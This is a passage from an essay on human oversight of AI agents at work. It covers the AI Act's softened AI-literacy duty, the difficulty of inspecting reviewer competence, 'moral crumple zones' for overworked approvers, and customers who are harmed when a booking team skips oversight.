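A rule that binds everyone removes much of the disadvantage. Every US airline has to keep its pilots in practice, so none can undercut the others by cutting back on that practice. This works because an inspector can count landings. The "competence" that the AI Act requires is much harder to inspect, and a company that holds one training session might claim compliance as plausibly as one that tests its reviewers every quarter.

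The Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The 2026 regulation requires them only to take measures to support that knowledge, partly because the stricter duty was a burden on smaller firms. The booking team would probably have welcomed the change, since it has no training department and no staff to spare.

When companies don't pay for oversight, their employees' reputations may suffer. Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They want the companies that build agents to make the agents easier to inspect, and the organizations that use them to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt the work. Without these measures, an employee who approves 200 changes a day is still formally responsible for each one.

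Customers can be harmed too. If the booking team gives up its Friday mornings to keep up with its rival, most customers will get new features sooner, but those who need a table they can reach without steps will keep arriving at restaurants they can't enter.
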